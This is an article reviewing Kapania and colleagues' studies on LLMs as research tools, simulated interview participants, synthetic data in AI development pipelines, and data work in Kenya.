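Kapania began her doctorate in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers and companies were already using large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, for work that people used to do, such as answering surveys, labelling text and judging the output of other models. She had studied how AI teams treat the people who supply their data while at Google, and at Carnegie Mellon she also studied what happens when a model replaces those people.

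One of her co-authors there is Sarah Fox, an assistant professor in the university's Human-Computer Interaction Institute. Fox directs the Tech Solidarity Lab and studies how AI and automation affect essential work. During an internship at Microsoft Research, Kapania led a study of synthetic data, which is data generated by a model. The study appeared at FAccT, the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Her CV also lists an earlier session she organised there, in 2023, on involving users in testing and auditing algorithms.

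### Language models as research tools

In an early study of her own field, *I'm categorizing LLM as a productivity tool* (2024), Kapania, Ruiyi Wang and colleagues surveyed 50 HCI researchers who used language models in their work and interviewed 16 in October and November 2023. Kapania and Wang contributed equally to the paper. The researchers they studied used the models at every stage of a project, from finding ideas to writing the paper. They could name many ethical risks, including leaks of participants' private information and too much trust in the models' answers, but in their own projects they rarely dealt with these risks, or did so only in part.

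If a researcher pastes an interview with a domestic worker into a chatbot to look for themes, the worker, who agreed to talk to a university, may not know that a technology company now has her words. Researchers may see this problem but feel unable to solve it. Participants in the study felt they had little control over models that other organisations had built, lacked established best practices to follow, and had other priorities that came first. Kapania and colleagues want researchers to redesign how they obtain consent and to involve the ethics boards that approve research on people.

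*A hunt for the Snark* found a similar pattern among AI practitioners, who had nuanced ideas about annotator diversity but rarely acted on them. Kapania helped interpret both sets of interviews, which may partly explain the similarity. The survey may understate the neglect. Of the 77 people who passed its screening questions, 27 did not finish, and people who complete a questionnaire about ethics probably care more about the subject than most.

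### Interviewing a model

Some people propose going further and replacing the participant with a model. In 2023 a start-up called Synthetic Users advertised user research "without the users", and academics have tried language models in place of people in opinion surveys, experiments and interviews. Supporters hope to save time and money and, when the subject is painful, to spare people harm. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 qualitative researchers in the United States to try using a model this way. The paper appeared at CHI in 2025, according to dblp.

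Each researcher brought an anonymised transcript from a recent study and wrote a description of a participant. They then interviewed GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, as it played that role. They thought aloud during the interviews, which lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and compared the model's answers with what their human participants had said. Between March and June 2024, the group wrote 44 of these descriptions and asked 179 questions.

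Most of the researchers were sceptical at first, then surprised. Henri (all names are pseudonyms) had studied older people's use of assistive technology, and the model's answers about having no say over care-home routines closely matched their complaints. Nadia, who often recruited through social media, realised that her own method could also miss people with little presence online. The researchers' doubts returned as they asked more questions. The answers averaged about 356 words, and Mario complained that they overwhelmed him with detail but lacked depth.

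Cameron tested the model with two imaginary students. She described the first as a low-income, 18-year-old Latina from Southeast Texas who would be a first-generation college student and had just got into an Ivy League school. She described the second only as "a college applicant who has been admitted to an Ivy League university". The model gave the second student an early start on preparation, plenty of resources, extracurricular activities and a supportive family. This student's main difficulty was balancing schoolwork with deadlines. Cameron saw a "deficit framing" in the Latina student's answers, which overlooked the strengths of the student's community.

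The two descriptions differ in ethnicity, income, region and family education, so the comparison cannot show which detail changed the answers. A poorer student might well report more obstacles. Cameron's objection is stronger where it draws on her interviews. Many of her participants challenged the idea that success simply rewards merit, while the model's default student took that idea for granted. A researcher without those interviews would have had less reason to doubt the answers.

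Adding detail did not solve the problem. When Nolan supplied extensive background, the model "repeated the persona back to me". Other answers tied opinions directly to identity, opening with phrases such as "Being non-binary and Black", although real participants often don't explain their experiences that way.

### What a better model could fix

Kapania and colleagues group the researchers' objections into six limitations. One is that the model's answers lacked "palpability", the particular people, places and events that make an account feel like real experience. Ride-sharing drivers had told Daria about incidents such as a car breaking down on a Saturday evening, while the model tended to produce neat lists of concerns.

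Another problem is the erasure of communities' own perspectives. The model relied on stereotypes and answered more cautiously than people do. Occupational therapists at first gave Henri the recommended answer, that they try not to separate people with dementia from other residents. On the fourth day, they said they had to separate them during many activities. Henri thought a model might give the recommended answer but would miss the contradiction.

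Better models may reduce both problems. The team tested only GPT-4-turbo, which is now old, and did not train it further to play particular people. Developers train commercial assistants to be polite and harmless, but a company could train one differently for research.

Researchers would find it harder to tell whose view an answer represents. Elliot, who studies workers' opinions of AI, found that the model mixed a worker's perspective with benefits that managers believe in. Daria called the result a "simulacrum of stories that people shared", which gave the paper its title. Knowing the model's sources would help, because an answer about driving for Uber means something different if it comes from a drivers' forum rather than the company's testimonials. But an answer could still blend many people's accounts, and the researcher could not ask any of them what they meant.

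Simulation also gives researchers more influence over the result. They choose who the participant is and can keep rewording the instructions until the answers look right. Real participants can challenge a researcher's assumptions. Daria had assumed that the apps told drivers little, but some drivers said they got all the information they needed. A newer model might disagree more readily, but the researcher would still control how much it disagreed.

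The objections about consent would remain even if the answers were excellent. People whose online posts helped train the model never agreed to take part in the study, and a model may generate answers on topics a real participant would refuse to discuss. The researchers feared that simulation would delegitimize qualitative research by making interviews look like a slow way to collect text. They also use interviews to build relationships with communities, some of which have good reason to distrust academics.

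A more convincing model could make matters worse. If it produced the story of the breakdown on Saturday evening, including the street and the driver's mood, the story would read like evidence even though no driver's car had broken down.

Tests of simulated survey respondents have had mixed results. Kapania and colleagues cite Lisa Argyle and her co-authors, who argued that models could reproduce human results when researchers gave the models realistic social backgrounds. Another team used a model to fill in missing answers in opinion polls, and the model's accuracy varied with the social class, politics and identity of the person it simulated. In a third comparison, models misrepresented groups such as visually impaired people and erased differences within them. Simulated interviews are harder to check than simulated polls because there are no real totals to compare them with, and interviewers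 often want to learn something that nobody thought to ask about.

### The surrogate effect

The paper's larger argument draws on the "surrogate effect", a term from Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora's book *Surrogate Humanity*. It describes how technologies that supposedly free people from degrading tasks hide the workers those technologies depend on. Kapania and colleagues apply this idea to simulated participants. A simulated driver replaces a real one who could have spoken, and also hides the drivers whose posts the model may have learned from and the workers, often underpaid, who labelled its data.

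The point about hidden labour applies to every use of a language model, including uses that Kapania and her co-authors consider more appropriate, so it is not a specific objection to simulated interviews. The displacement of participants is specific to these interviews, which makes it the better argument.

Kapania and co-authors advise against simulated participants in most cases. They recommend that researchers who do use them choose the model with the community in mind, disclose its use and ask community members to check the findings. This check would remove much of the convenience, because researchers who can reach community members could usually interview them instead. The study's participants saw some possible smaller uses, such as trying out questions before a study, training new interviewers or simulating members of hate groups who would be unsafe to meet, but they reached no consensus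 on any of these.

The study is better evidence of what interviewers fear losing than of how well simulation works. The researchers knew they were questioning a model, and their profession depends on talking to people, so they had reasons to look for faults. Asking them to judge unlabelled transcripts would have shown whether they could tell simulated interviews from real ones. The simulated interviews were also short, whereas Henri's therapists spoke more openly over several days.

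### Synthetic data in AI development

AI companies were already using models in place of people on a large scale. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 29 people from 14 organisations in the United States between May and August 2024. Nineteen were practitioners building generative AI, and ten were experts in responsible AI.

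In the paper, an "auxiliary model" is a model that produces data for building or testing another. Practitioners used them at nearly every stage of development. Some practitioners generated legal documents or medical records for training when privacy rules kept them from using real ones. Others trained a small, cheap model on the output of a large one. In testing, an auxiliary model could write the questions, simulate the user and grade the answers. Several practitioners did not at first think of these grades as data, though the grades replace labels that human annotators used to supply.

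Cost and speed were the main reasons for using synthetic data. A cybersecurity expert might spend up to 45 minutes producing a single example of an attack on a chatbot. At one organisation, dozens of teams evaluated their models every week, and human reviewers could not have kept up. Synthetic data also seemed to come with fewer legal duties. One practitioner's team had to delete customers' feedback after 30 days but could keep a synthetic version. Practitioners admitted, however, that the law here was a "gray area".

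Practitioners also hoped for control, but often didn't get it. One wanted test questions that reflected many social and cultural identities, but found that "all the responses were about tacos" because a single example mentioning Mexican food had overridden other instructions. The same practitioner tried using an ordinary commercial model to test a chatbot for stereotypes. When the chatbot refused to produce one, the auxiliary model praised it for refusing, and the test made no progress.

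### Checking data that nobody collected

Most practitioners checked synthetic data by scrolling through it, which they called "eyeballing" or "spot-checking", though many faults are not easy to spot. A few ran small studies with doctors or other specialists, or trained a model on a small batch to see whether its performance improved. One team relied on the auxiliary model's confidence in its own output. Another practitioner measured diversity mainly by counting the examples that were not redundant, so a thousand different questions about tacos could count as diverse.

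Using the same model at several stages makes errors harder to find. One practitioner suggested that if GPT-4 grades its own answers and another model's, it will probably rate its own higher. A group that is missing from the synthetic training data may also be missing from the synthetic test data, much as unrecorded attacks were missing from both halves of the poaching data in the cascades study. Practitioners knew they should check more, but they had deadlines to meet.

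Some also asked models to play members of particular groups and ran into Cameron's problem. One practitioner said the result "almost feels like a caricature", because most of the text a model learns from is about such groups rather than by them.

Even so, Kapania and colleagues object less to synthetic data than the simulated-participants paper does to simulated interviews. They argue that many evaluations might not happen without it, and that automatic grading could spare annotators from some violent material. The difference is defensible, because a chatbot that explains to an imaginary user how to build a bomb has still failed. But such a test can't measure how often real users come to harm. As one practitioner pointed out, the average user doesn't ask how to make a bomb, and more natural questions may bring out subtler harms, such as bias in the workplace.

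All four authors worked for a large technology company during the research and acknowledge that this may have shaped how they framed the risks. The practitioners they studied were all in the United States and mostly worked with text. Some were still choosing between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the study covers an early stage of a fast-changing practice.

The authors found no settled best practices. They advise teams to choose an auxiliary model for the task instead of assuming that the newest is best, and to write down what good data would look like before checking for it. They also want better records of how teams generate data, and a say for the communities the data is supposed to represent. One practitioner's team had already tried and failed several times to improve its documentation because it worked too fast, which suggests advice alone will not be enough.

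For that reason the paper's proposals for regulation may matter more. Regulation could require companies that make auxiliary models to disclose how well the models generate data in particular fields, with guidance on suitable uses. It could also require developers who use these models to document their prompts, settings and any changes to the output. This would go further than the November 2024 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which recommended that developers describe how they generated synthetic training data and name the models they used, but did not extend this to synthetic data for testing.

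### Data work in Kenya

Development with auxiliary models still needs human work. Kapania and colleagues ask whether data workers will lose jobs, move up or turn from creators into "custodians of data quality". They leave the question open. Kapania returned to these workers in *The plan is just survival*, a CHI 2026 paper on data work in Kenya. Its co-authors include Fox, Miceli and Abdelkadir.

Kenya is a regional hub for data work. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) includes an independent, anonymous survey of 134 data workers there. Of these, 120 labelled data, 67 moderated content, 52 cleaned data and 33 verified user preferences, and many did several of these jobs at once. Women generally reported lower salaries than men, but also less experience and shorter hours, which may explain part of the gap.

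Researchers call the conditions in this industry a "regime of entrapment". *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (AlgorithmWatch, 2026) uses the phrase for a system that attracts workers with "jobs of the future" and then keeps them in stressful, badly paid work under opaque software. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, gathered the workers' accounts in this article itself, so they are not findings of the CHI paper.

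According to these accounts, employers put workers "on the bench", meaning the workers are unpaid but must stay on call, which makes it hard to take another job. Lilian, a former moderator in Nairobi, spent months at a time on the bench and struggled to pay for rent and food. When there is work, software scores workers' speed and accuracy, and the scores affect shifts, bonuses and contract renewals. The hourly targets are similar to those Chandhiramowuli saw in India, but here many workers must meet them while viewing disturbing material. Aman, who comes from Ethiopia's Tigray region, had to make instant decisions about ambiguous posts from the war there, under a system whose demands affected his bonuses.

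Leaving the industry is also difficult. Workers get no recognised certificate for years of labelling, and non-compete clauses can keep them from moving on. One man kept numerous CVs for different online tasks and said he effectively had "no CV". AlgorithmWatch found workers through direct contact and a survey sent to private messaging groups, but does not say how many people responded. The workers' accounts explain how people can get stuck in the industry, but not how common this is.

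Kenyan workers have formed groups such as the Data Labelers Association and the African Content Moderators Union to seek fair pay, transparent contracts and psychological support. They are not asking for the jobs to disappear, which complicates the case for using auxiliary models to grade violent material. Moderators who no longer have to view it may also lose the pay for that work.
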